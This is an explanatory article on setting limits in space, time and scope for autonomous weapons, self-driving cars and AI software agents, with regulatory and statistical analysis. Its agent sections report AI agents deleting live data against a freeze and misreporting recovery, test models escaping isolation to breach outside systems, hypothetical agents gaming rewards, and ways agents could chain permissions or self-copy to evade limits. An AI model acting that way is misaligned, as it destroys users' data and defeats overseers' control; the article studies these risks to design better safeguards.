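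The ICRC wants to exclude people as targets because it finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon aimed at people wouldn't create a significant risk of unlawful attacks. The weapon would have to recognise civilians and also soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. A soldier can surrender in a second by raising both hands, and no limit on the weapon's area or hours of operation can account for that. The ICRC also worries that police forces, armed groups or terrorists would acquire these weapons.

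The ICRC argues for the second addition on the grounds that some targets are lawful only for a time. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may be an ordinary bus again by the time the weapon strikes. A tank doesn't change in this way. The restriction would have a military drawback, though, because armies would need other weapons to attack bridges, buildings and lorries that are lawful targets only because of how the enemy uses them.

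In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement made midway through the review conference, the ICRC urged states to act at once to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. The ICRC later regretted that they had not agreed on an immediate mandate to negotiate.

Much of the list of limits comes from *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Vincent Boulanin, Neil Davison and colleagues sorted the ways to control a weapon into three groups. The first restricts the weapon, by limiting its target types, operating time and area, and by including a way to shut it down. The second controls the environment, for example by using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or by keeping civilians out with barriers and warnings. In the third, people supervise the weapon and can intervene.

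The paragraph in the UN draft contains measures from the first and third groups but little from the second. Drone operators in Europe can fly with less evidence of safety only if they first count the people underneath or control the ground. The December draft includes a perimeter to protect civilians, but no check that the area inside it is empty.

### The American directive

The US Department of Defense has its own rule on time and area in Directive 3000.09, which the think tank CNAS (2023) has published with expert comments. The directive covers autonomous weapons from design to use and includes guided munitions that can select targets automatically.

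US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires testing to show that a weapon completes its engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The first version of the directive, from 2012, mentioned only the time frame, and the version of 25 January 2023 added the area. *Target Selection by AWS* (Sari, 2026) still cites the 2023 version.

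The directive is more demanding than the UN draft in one respect, because it specifies what a weapon must do when it reaches its limits. It also requires tests in realistic conditions and controls that are "readily understandable to trained operators", according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). But the limits are whatever the commander intends, so a week-long search of a province could satisfy the wording as well as a ten-minute search of a valley. The directive is also an internal policy, which the department can change without asking other states.

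### Damage before people regain control

Paul Scharre of CNAS, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, gives a more general reason for limits in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He argues that the risk of an autonomous weapon depends on both how likely it is to fail and how much damage it can do before people regain control, so two weapons with the same failure rate can carry very different risks.

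One of Scharre's cases is the Patriot, an American air-defence system that can detect, track and fire on incoming missiles largely automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries mistook a British Tornado and, about ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18 for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. Crews were supervising the batteries, and each accident ended with the loss of one aircraft. Scharre worries that a fully autonomous weapon with a similar fault might keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition.

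Suppose an army has deployed 20 autonomous guns with the same software. Each gun can attack six targets a minute and has ammunition for 60 attacks. One of them develops a fault that makes it fire at the wrong targets.

| Time until people regain control | Wrongful attacks by one gun | By all 20 guns |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 3 | 60 |
| 2 minutes | 12 | 240 |
| 10 minutes | 60 | 1,200 |
| 1 hour | 60 | 1,200 |

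The magazines are empty after ten minutes, so their capacity is the last authority limit. If each gun has to stop after three attacks until an operator approves more, the figures are 3 and 60 in every row. Scharre also stresses the danger shown in the last column, that identical weapons can share a fault and all fail in the same conditions.

The Patriot accidents were competence errors, and they also show the limits of supervision. The crews were there to prevent such mistakes, but they trusted the system's classification or had too little time to question it. They probably did more to limit the number of aircraft lost than to prevent the first loss.

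### Civilians who arrive after the launch

A fixed perimeter confines the weapon but doesn't stop people from entering. Suppose a commander sends drones to destroy ten tanks parked in an area of 40 square kilometres with a road running through it. Five civilian vehicles are in the area at any time, and 30 enter every hour. The drones recognise 95% of tanks, find them within minutes, and mistake 1% of the civilian vehicles they see for tanks.

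| Operating time | Civilian vehicles seen | Expected wrong matches | Share of all matches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 15 | 0.15 | 2% |
| 2 hours | 65 | 0.65 | 6% |
| 12 hours | 365 | 3.65 | 28% |
| 24 hours | 725 | 7.25 | 43% |

The perimeter and the quality of the drones' sensors are the same in every row. The drones become less accurate because they run out of tanks to target while civilians keep arriving. A commander who looked at the area before the launch would have seen only five vehicles.

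A cap of ten engagements greatly reduces attacks on civilian vehicles if the tanks are present. On average, the drones use 9.5 engagements on tanks, which leaves about half an engagement for civilian vehicles, even if the drones fly all day. But if the tanks leave before the drones arrive, the drones would still attack an average of about seven civilian vehicles in 24 hours, because the cap is too high to prevent it.

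If the target profile itself were wrong and matched every lorry, and one civilian vehicle in ten were a lorry, the drones would match six or seven lorries in two hours and about 72 in a day. The cap of ten would then matter much more than it did for the occasional misreading. A shorter operating time helps with both errors.

The perimeter also doesn't contain all the effects of a strike. Fragments fly past it, and destroying a power line inside it can cut off electricity to a hospital outside.

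### A picture that gets older

The commander's assessment becomes less reliable with every hour, even if nobody enters the area. Suppose the chance that the bus in the ICRC's example is still carrying soldiers halves every hour. After 15 minutes it is 84%, but after three hours it is 12.5%. A weapon that strikes after three hours would probably hit a civilian bus.

The time limit should therefore start when somebody last looked at the area. If the newest photograph is three hours old when the drone takes off, a one-hour limit on its flight allows a strike based on information that is four hours old. By then the chance that the bus is a lawful target is about 6%. The December draft limits the duration of the operation, which doesn't include the time between the photograph and takeoff.

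The ICRC's restriction to tanks, radars and similar objects would rule out attacks on buses, but it would not address the risk to civilians near a permitted target. A radar that stood alone in a field at noon may have a column of refugees beside it at two o'clock. The radar is still a lawful target, but the expected civilian harm has changed, and the drone may have no way to weigh it. A short time limit helps because such changes are less likely in ten minutes than in ten hours. The limit matters more on a city street, which can fill with people in a minute, than on the open ocean, where very little may change in a week.

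### An opponent who wants the limits to fail

An enemy will try to trick an autonomous weapon. Many drones work out their position from satellite signals, so an enemy who broadcasts false signals may be able to lead a drone across its perimeter without its geofence registering a violation. An independent source of position data, such as motion sensors, makes the geofence more robust, though errors in those sensors build up during a long flight. A time limit enforced by an onboard clock is harder to interfere with.

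An opponent can also exploit tight limits. If it learns that the radar-hunting drones stay for two hours, it can switch its radars off for that long. It can set out cheap decoys to use up a cap of ten engagements. Armies therefore have reason to want loose limits and to keep the exact figures secret, which may help explain why the drafts contain no figures.

A weapon's owner can undo limits set in software, so a group that buys or captures a drone might remove its timer and change its target profile. The December draft included a paragraph against manufacturing, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that can't comply with humanitarian law. The chair deleted it on 3 September 2026. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and he thought "should" might weaken obligations that states already had.

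## Can the same limits be set for AI agents that work in software?

An AI agent that works in software, such as one that answers a shop's e-mails, is a language model that acts through other programs. It reads a task in ordinary words, chooses a tool such as a file editor or a payment system, looks at the result and chooses again until the task is done. A perimeter on a map can't confine such an agent, but operators can still limit it in space, time and scope, often more exactly than they can limit a car. However, agents can also look for ways around a limit, and in 2026 some got out of the environments where AI companies were testing them.

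### Accounts, budgets and tools

For a software agent, space means the accounts, files and networks it can reach. Operators can limit time by capping the length of a session, but a fast agent may do a day's work in a minute, so they also cap its spending or number of steps. Scope covers the tools the agent may use, with stricter rules for irreversible actions.

The table shows limits for an imaginary agent that handles refunds for an online shop.

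| Dimension | Limit | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Space | Orders from the last 90 days, no staff records, no internet | Database permissions, firewall |
| Time | Sessions of 8 hours, $30 of computing | A scheduler that ends the program, a spending meter |
| Scope | Refunds of up to $50, at most 20 an hour, no deletions | The payment system, database permissions |

The agent can pay out at most 50 × 20 × 8 = $8,000 in a session. Suppose the shop rewards it for high customer ratings. Customers who get refunds give high ratings, so the agent learns to refund anyone who asks, and on a busy day the loss comes close to $8,000. If the agent had a sound objective but misread one order in 50, it would pay about three wrong refunds, or $160. As in the farm example, the ceiling predicts the loss from a bad objective much better than the loss from occasional errors.

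The ceiling covers only refunds, though. The agent also writes to customers, and it could raise its ratings by promising free replacements that the shop then has to honour. A payment system can reject a refund of $51, but no permission setting controls what the agent promises in a message, so a person or another program would have to read the messages before they go out.

### A code freeze that froze nothing

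In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), a report in the AI Incident Database. The agent deleted his live database anyway, wiping records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). It then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

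The agent also wrote that it had "panicked". A language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, so it's hard to tell whether this was an objective error or a competence error. Either way, the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still delete the live database because its account had permission to delete it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it "should never be possible". The company began to separate development databases from the ones customers use, which Masad said would prevent such deletions "categorically", according to Tom's Hardware. An agent without access to the live database can't delete it, even if it misunderstands a freeze. Replit also worked on a mode in which the agent can only plan and discuss.

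Instructions may work most of the time, but an agent takes so many steps that even rare failures add up. An agent that obeys a freeze 99.9% of the time, and has 200 chances a day to break it, will break it about once every five days. Instructions are therefore a poor way to protect the only copy of a database, but they are still useful for rules that can't be enforced through permissions, such as not making promises to customers.

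AI agents have continued to delete data since then. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports a deletion in April 2026 that took nine seconds. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a coding agent that reportedly deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds in September.

### Describing the envelope of a general-purpose model

Before setting permissions, an operator has to decide what the agent is for. Khlaaf's operational design domain (ODD) for general AI systems has five categories:

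- the application, such as health, law or finance
- the people involved, from users to those whose data the system processes
- the parts of the system through which harm could arise, such as its training data or its interfaces
- protected characteristics, such as age, disability and language
- assets, including data, money and computing power

Each application needs its own risk assessment. A model that handles refunds and also drafts letters to hospital patients would need two, because a wrong date could be dangerous in a patient's letter but only a nuisance in a refund. Assessors combine each hazard's probability with its severity. Khlaaf accepts that the probability is harder to estimate, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

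She also wants operators to specify what any human in the loop is supposed to do. Her list of possible roles includes both correcting the system's mistakes and being a "warm body". An operator who just promises human oversight could mean either.

These categories help an assessor find risks, but they don't limit the agent. None of them covers time or how often an agent may repeat an action, though Khlaaf encourages organisations to add their own categories. The shop could fully describe its refund agent under all five categories and still forget to cap the number of refunds per hour.

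### SecODD and automated cyber defence

*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) comes closer to rules that a program could check. It adapts the ODD to agents that defend computer networks by, for instance, disconnecting an infected machine. These agents are useful because attacks move fast, but a mistaken response can do as much damage as an attack.

A security ODD has four dimensions. The table simplifies their example for a company's security team.

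| Dimension | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Machines and accounts that customers don't depend on | Live accounts with wide powers, services for customers |
| Time | Supervised normal operation, approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migrations, software releases, change freezes |
| Data | Public and internal data, personal data of low sensitivity | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets |
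| Responses | Observe, alert, slow traffic, isolate one machine | Revoke everyone's credentials, change rules that affect several customers |

Formally, the ODD is a set of permitted combinations:

*ODD* ⊆ *assets* × *times* × *data* × *responses*

Unlike the designers of a car's ODD, a security team could go through every combination. Four kinds of asset, four time windows, three levels of sensitivity and seven responses make 336 combinations, and a program can look up the right one before the agent acts. The machines and data already carry labels, so the program doesn't have to interpret images, as a car does to judge the depth of a puddle, but the labels have to be correct.

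SecODD also defines four control states, which determine how much the agent may do without a person:

- **Advisory.** The agent proposes an action and a person approves it.
- **Reversible automated.** The agent acts alone, but only if someone can undo the action within a set time. An example is putting a machine in quarantine for a few minutes.
- **High-impact automated.** The agent takes serious actions that people have authorised in advance and must review afterwards, such as freezing an account that a critical service uses.
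- **Halt.** The agent stops and keeps only the minimum of powers.

Operators need at least two independent channels for moving an agent into the halt state, so that they can still stop it if one connection fails. Kang and colleagues also want to measure human supervision as the probability that a qualified person overrides the agent within a set time. If staff manage this in 18 of 20 drills, the estimate is 90%, while a supervisor who is present but unable to intervene would score close to zero.

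### A migration mistaken for ransomware

Kang and colleagues test the framework on a hypothetical mistake. A defence agent notices files being renamed in bulk on an important server. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment, often looks like this. The agent cuts the server off from the network, ends everyone's sessions and freezes the account that the service runs on. But the renaming was part of a migration the company had approved, and the agent has taken down a service customers were using.

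An auditor then goes through four checks.

| Check | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance with the ODD | The combination of asset, time, data and response was permitted, or an exception applied | Fail |
| Evidence | At least 95% of the required records are available | Pass |
| Human supervision | In 95% of cases, people can override the agent within the set time | Pass |
| Recovery | Staff have rehearsed undoing the action | Pass |

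The agent fails the conformance test because the company hadn't entered the migration in the ODD. The other three checks pass, yet customers lost the service. Only the ODD could have prevented the outage, though records and rehearsals help people repair the damage and work out who was responsible.

This is a competence error. An agent without information about a migration can't detect that it has left its ODD. Kang and colleagues propose that the agent fall back to the advisory state whenever it lacks current information about planned changes. It would then propose the isolation to a person who might know about the migration. They also propose requiring two independent signs of ransomware before the agent isolates anything.

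The second rule matters because SecODD allows exceptions in emergencies. It may temporarily let the agent isolate a live server if there are strong signs of ransomware and fresh proof that the systems involved are trustworthy. But a false alarm looks like an emergency to the agent, so the exception could give it more power when it is wrong.

It can also be unclear which control state an action belongs in. The paper lists freezing a critical service's account as a high-impact action, yet in this scenario the agent does it in the reversible state. If the freeze had been classified as high-impact, two people would have had to approve it, and the supervision check might also have failed. The scenarios are thought experiments, and Kang and colleagues have no data from working security teams.

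In their other scenario, maintenance leaves a company's clocks slightly wrong. One-time login codes depend on the time, so many people's logins fail at once. The agent mistakes the failures for an attack and revokes the whole organisation's credentials. Kang and colleagues recommend removing that power from the agent by default, and note that nothing capped the number of accounts it could affect.

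The sample ODD has a similar gap. It allows the agent to isolate a machine but doesn't limit how many it may isolate in a row. Suppose a company rewards its agent for closing alerts quickly. Isolating a machine closes the alert whether or not there was an attack, so the agent could isolate 400 laptops in a morning, and each isolation would pass the conformance test.

### Trade-offs an agent may settle alone

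Even a good list of permitted actions leaves choices open, because two permitted ways of doing a job can differ in cost, speed or fairness. In *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025) propose a value-aligned operational design domain (ODD), which specifies the goals a system may sacrifice on its own and when someone else has to decide.

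The limits were designed for vehicles. In one example, a car on a motorway may choose between lower emissions, a shorter journey and smoother traffic. It can start only if it doesn't plan to leave the motorway within the next 60 seconds. The driver accepts a journey up to 20% longer than expected. If the car is 85% confident that the journey will exceed this, it asks the driver what to do. On a trip that should take 100 minutes, the car would ask once it was 85% sure of needing more than 120. If it were only 80% sure, it would carry on without asking, even if it expected the trip to take three hours.

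A company could write similar rules for a coding agent. The agent might be allowed to write less tidy code to finish earlier, or to raise running costs by up to 20%, but never to trade away customers' privacy. These rules would partly limit the harm if the agent's objective gave its goals the wrong weights. If it gave too much weight to finishing early, for example, the company would get untidy code and somewhat higher running costs.

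The weakness is that the agent itself has to notice the conflict and forecast the result. An agent rewarded only for speed has no reason to forecast costs carefully. The company could instead measure costs and automatically pause the agent when they have risen by 20%, but it can't measure privacy this way.

Rakow and colleagues admit that nobody has settled what it means for a system to uphold a value. They suggest approximating it with targets, such as putting the environment ahead of efficiency for more than half of the distance travelled. Such a target is another proxy, because a car could meet it by favouring the environment only on stretches where doing so adds no travel time.

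### Why military command resists specification

Armed forces are buying AI agents to help commanders plan operations and assign units. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined 240 documented practices for testing military AI and the assumptions behind them. One common assumption is that testers can describe in advance what a system might do. Engineers can describe a driving ODD fairly well in terms of weather, road types and speeds, but the conditions in a command post are harder to describe because an enemy is trying to change them.

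Some of their reasons also apply to civilian agents. An agent decides while it runs which sources to consult, and the text it finds there may contain instructions that somebody planted. It can also gain tools after its approval. For example, when an ally connects its own system to a shared network, the agent can reach systems that nobody tested it with.

Lists of permitted actions can also be too coarse. In one example, an agent proposes two reassignments. One would move a maintenance unit between support areas. The other would move a unit that protects the main attacking force, leaving that force exposed an hour before the attack. A rule that lets the agent reassign units permits both. Similarly, permission to delete files covers both a temporary file and the only copy of a company's accounts.

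A commander could require approval for every reassignment, but the agent would then control how many requests the staff have to read, and it produces most of them when the staff are busiest. Richard and colleagues warn that officers who approve nearly every request have in effect handed the decision to the agent.

They still see a use for limits. They think testers can support narrower claims, for example that an agent is trustworthy in one stated role, and that a separate program checks its most consequential actions against precise rules before they take effect, much as a shield does for a controller. The difficulty is writing rules precise enough to check, such as "never reassign a unit that is protecting the main force" rather than "don't endanger the operation". They argue mostly from public documents, largely American, British and NATO ones, and ran no tests of their own.

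### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents they were testing had left the test environments. Richard and colleagues see these failures as a sign that AI testing in general is still largely improvised.

OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to measure the full risk while testing their hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

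Unlike MCAS and Knight Capital's router, these models had learned their behaviour, and they got through a boundary built to contain them, as we would expect from the argument about the chalk circle. OpenAI counts the episode as misaligned activity, which puts it closer to an objective error than to a blunder. But the models were working on a task that rewards finding weaknesses, with some of their safeguards removed, so we can infer little from the incident about how often an agent processing refunds would do this.

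### OpenAI's new limits

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models on 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in TIME (*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Over the next three months, the company tightened its limits in space, time and scope.

The limit in space is the simplest to adapt to software. OpenAI's most advanced models no longer have access to the live internet during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). The company described its wider approach in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. According to 日本時事新聞's account of that post, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway.

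OpenAI also reduced standing privileges, the permissions an account holds even when it doesn't need them. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company rearranged its network so that breaking into one job doesn't automatically give access to the others. The single-failure rule for drones has the same purpose.

The time limits concern how quickly people respond. Under a rule from August, a process that triggers an alert stops unless somebody clears the alert within 30 minutes, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). This is a sensible default because the process stops if nobody is paying attention, whereas Knight Capital's router kept trading.

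In November OpenAI presented *Control Room*, a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI says it can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It covers every job in which a research model produces output, and also stops the output if Control Room itself fails. An earlier alert hadn't led to the stop that people expected, which gave OpenAI a reason to build the system, according to Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter plus*.

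The 35 seconds start only when someone decides to stop the job. If an alert waited for the full 30 minutes first, the halt would account for about 2% of the delay. Even 35 seconds is long for software. The agent that deleted 48,000 files was removing about 480 a second, so about 17,000 would have been lost before a 35-second halt took effect. The same halt would have come too late for the database that vanished in nine seconds. Control Room doesn't cover those agents, which were working for customers, but the arithmetic would be the same for a research model. A fast halt can cut short a long series of harmful actions, but to prevent a single destructive command, the operator has to withhold the permission the agent would need to run it.

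### What a car can't do

A self-driving car may leave its operating limits by accident, for example when it starts to rain, but an AI agent may search for a gap in its limits. Suppose one in 10,000 attempts to cross a boundary succeeds. A car that drifts up to its boundary by accident ten times a year has a 0.1% chance of crossing it that year. An agent that makes 5,000 different attempts in a day has a 39% chance of getting through that day, and there is a more than 99% chance that at least one of ten copies working in parallel gets through. (This treats the attempts as independent, which real ones wouldn't be.) A boundary that is good enough against accidents can therefore give almost no protection against an agent that searches for gaps. The number of attempts doesn't matter if there is no gap, which is a reason to use a few simple limits that engineers can check thoroughly.

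Khlaaf distinguishes between safety, which protects the world from a system, and security, which protects a system from hostile outsiders. This distinction is less clear for an agent that searches for gaps in its limits, because the operator has to defend those limits against the agent itself.

Distance also offers no protection in software. A straying drone has to cross its safety margins, which gives the pilot a few seconds to react, but an agent can reach a server on another continent in a fraction of a second. Protection depends on the number of barriers in between, and a chain of permissions can remove them. Suppose the refund agent's account can read a settings file that contains the password for a backup server, and that server can write to the shop's 12 databases. The agent officially has access to one database, but it can reach all 12. Whoever sets the boundary has to follow such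 chains to the end and check again whenever somebody adds a tool.

Budgets are harder to enforce when agents can copy themselves. If an agent with $30 to spend can start ten helpers with $30 each, and each helper can start ten more, 111 agents can spend $3,330 in total. Similarly, the reset in MCAS let repeated tail movements add up to more than the cap on each one. The agents' total stays at $30 if all the helpers draw on the original budget. Copying is a worse problem when information leaks, because a private file can be in a thousand places the day after it leaves the company, and stopping the agent doesn't delete those copies.

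Software is in some respects easier to limit than a car, because a stopped agent doesn't block an ambulance. It may leave a job half done, with 4,000 of 10,000 records in a new format and the rest in the old one, but databases can group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Operators can also copy their data. The shop could let an agent reorganise a duplicate of its customer database overnight, and have someone compare it with the original in the morning before accepting the changes. Lemkin got his data back because there was a way to restore it, despite what the agent told him. These methods can't undo a refund, an e-mail or anything else that has already left the shop.

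## What evidence justifies widening the limits?

Suppose the shop's refund agent has worked for a year without a wrong refund, and the owner wants to raise its cap from $50 to $500. Every refund that year was for $50 or less, so the record doesn't show how the agent would treat a customer who demands $400. A robotaxi company that has only driven in dry cities has the same problem when it wants to expand to a snowy one.

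### The rule of three

Even inside the envelope, a record without failures only limits how high the failure rate is likely to be. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is close to *e*<sup>−*pn*</sup> when *p* is small. It falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, if a drone has landed safely 300 times, its crash rate could still be as high as about one in 100 landings at that confidence level.

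In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to cars. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower, a driverless fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death. One hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

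Waymo had driven 271 million miles by June 2026, which is close to the first figure. But the company changed its software and service areas over those miles, and the rule strictly applies to one system in one set of conditions.

Now suppose a fleet has driven 10 million miles without a failure, but only 5,000 of them in snow and none on ice.

| Conditions | Miles without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
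|---|---|---|
| All conditions together | 10 million | 3 per 10 million miles |
| Snow | 5,000 | 6 per 10,000 miles |
| Ice | 0 | None |

The bound for snow is 2,000 times as high as the bound for the whole record. If the company moved to a northern city and drove 100,000 miles in snow each winter, its clean record would be compatible with as many as 60 failures a winter. A high failure rate in snow would hardly have shown up in the fleet's average, because only 0.05% of the miles were driven in snow. If cars failed 1,000 times as often in snow as in dry weather, the average would be only about 50% higher than the dry-weather rate.

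The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. Fifty cars that drive 100 miles each in one snowstorm all meet the same kind of snow, so their 5,000 miles are weaker evidence than 5,000 miles spread over 20 storms.

### Mapping the conditions a record covers

Before widening an operational design domain (ODD), an operator needs to know which conditions its record covers. The method by Christensen and colleagues, which scores new conditions by how close they are to recorded ones, can produce such a map:

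1. Engineers sort their records into conditions inside and outside the ODD, merge near-duplicates and set some of the inside records aside.
2. The software gives each remaining inside record a bell-shaped function, wide where records are close together and narrow where a record is isolated.
3. It combines the functions into one score, which is 1 minus the product of (1 − each value). Values of 0.5 and 0.6 give 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8.
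4. If a condition from outside the ODD scores too high, the software shrinks the function that contributes most and checks again.
5. It uses the reserved records to choose a threshold that wrongly excludes only a set share of conditions like those on record, such as 10%.

Merging duplicates prevents a car from earning a wider ODD by driving down the same sunny street a thousand times.

Christensen and colleagues tried the method on the vertical and horizontal parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, where they already knew the correct ODD. More than 99% of the conditions that the method accepted were inside the ODD. But at the 10% threshold it recognised only 59% of the valid test conditions for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part, because the records didn't cover large parts of the ODD.

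The researchers also compared their method with a simpler one that stretches a boundary around all the records like a rubber band. In a test on the vertical part, the simpler method accepted 55% of conditions from a region the researchers had deliberately excluded. Their own method accepted 4%, and under 1% once they marked records from that region as outside.

The map shows which conditions have plenty of data, but the system may still be unsafe in them. If the taxis had driven often but badly in snow, snow would still be inside the operational design domain (ODD) unless somebody labelled those records as outside. The map is therefore most useful for finding conditions with too little evidence, and the operator needs separate tests to show that the system can handle them.

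### Testing conditions in the right proportions

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* describes a way to plan such tests. Testers list what can occur in the ODD and divide each property into classes, such as calm, weak, moderate and strong wind. They estimate how often each class occurs and how the classes depend on one another. Snow, for example, usually comes with cold. An algorithm uses these estimates to calculate the probability of every combination of classes, and the testers draw test cases at random according to those probabilities.

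The proportions can change the result considerably. In one of the paper's examples, an image classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% when tested on 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on 100 cats and 900 dogs. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is 90.7%.

The paper also gives formulas for the number of tests. To measure a failure rate of about *p* to within a margin *d*, testers need

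*n* ≥ (*z*/*d*)² × *p*

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Measuring a rate of about 1 in 1,000 to within 0.5 in 1,000 takes about 15,400 tests.

An operator that wants to expand can reuse old test results by re-weighting them to match the conditions in the new area. Suppose a self-driving taxi fails once per million miles on dry roads and 200 times per million in snow. It would fail about 1.1 times per million miles in a city where 0.05% of driving is in snow, and about 21 times per million where the share is 10%. If the snow figure is based on very few miles, the estimate for the snowier city is nearly as uncertain as that figure. If the old tests included no ice, re-weighting them can't show how often the taxi would fail on it.

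An average over representative data can hide a group for which the system fails. The paper gives the example of a train that must fail to detect at most one person in 100 million. If light-skinned and dark-skinned people were equally common, a detector that missed one light-skinned person in 10 billion and two dark-skinned people in 100 million would meet this requirement on average. The paper proposes applying the requirement to each group separately, and a taxi company could likewise apply its requirement separately to driving in snow.

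The paper demonstrates the modelling on an example of automatic trains that includes weather, signals and road crossings. It cites earlier experiments on a simple example, in which choosing combinations using even rough estimates of the proportions worked better than ignoring how common the combinations are. Nobody has yet shown that the method leads to better decisions about where a system may operate.

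### Who decides?

Statistics can put a bound on a failure rate, but somebody has to decide which bound is low enough. Germany, Texas and California give this decision to different people.

In Germany, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022, last amended in May 2026) lets the operator draw the operating area but requires a public authority to approve it. The federal motor transport authority first approves the vehicle. The authority responsible for the area then checks that the vehicle can handle it, that the roads are suitable, and that the service won't endanger people significantly more than ordinary local traffic does. It may temporarily ban passengers and freight at the start, and it must revoke its approval if a car drives itself outside the area.

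A pilot project with a few vehicles can't drive enough miles to show how its death rate compares with that of local traffic, so the authority has to rely on tests and judgement. In June 2026 the association of TÜV inspection companies simulated such an examination in Berlin, according to Auto Bild's *Autonomes Fahren*.

The European Union also caps numbers, approving driverless vehicles only in small series of up to 1,500 a year, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages). The European Commission wanted to gather experience quickly with the first vehicles and planned to develop the rules for larger series by July 2024, but the cap still applied in May 2026.

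Most German robotaxi services are still pilots. *Robotaxis in Deutschland* (Kizilirmak, 2026) attributes this to a decision to put testing and proof of safety ahead of rapid growth. Waymo plans to open a commercial service in Munich in late 2027.

Texas leaves the choice of area to the company. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* requires a company that carries passengers or goods without a driver to get authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles. To get it, the company must state in writing that its vehicles can obey traffic law, can come to a safe stop if the system fails, and meet requirements such as insurance. It must also certify that it has given the state police a plan for emergency crews. If the application is complete, the department "shall approve" it. The authorisation doesn't expire, and cities may not add their own rules. A company could therefore expand from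 one district of Austin to the whole state without seeking approval for the new area.

These rules have been enforceable since 28 May 2026, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. They are still stricter than before, when Texas required no such authorisation. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) connects them with robotaxis blocking emergency crews. TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) announced a complaint process that lets the public report dangerous vehicles. But the department says it is unlikely to act unless a vehicle has caused or could cause serious injury, and many incidents in which a robotaxi blocks a fire engine would not meet that standard.

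California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues autonomous vehicle permits in stages: testing with a safety driver, testing without one and deployment to the public. A company has to describe its operational design domain (ODD) and needs the DMV's approval to widen it. To charge passengers, it also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission.

| | Germany | Texas | California |
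|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the area | The responsible public authority | Nobody | The DMV |
| What the authorities check | The vehicle, the roads and the supervision | That the application is complete | The company's evidence for its ODD |
| When they can withdraw permission | For example, if a car drives itself outside the area | If serious injury has occurred or is likely and the company doesn't correct the problem | If the cars endanger the public or the company misrepresents their safety |

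### How California suspended Cruise

On 10 August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. About a week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. At the DMV's request, Cruise halved its fleet, to at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

On 2 October a Cruise car pulled over with a pedestrian trapped underneath, in the crash described earlier. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment with immediate effect. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. According to the DMV, Cruise at first showed it only video that ended at the car's initial stop, before the car dragged the pedestrian. Cruise disputed this. The suspension still allowed Cruise to test with safety drivers. Cruise soon stopped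 driverless operation across the United States, and General Motors ended its funding of the robotaxi business in December 2024.

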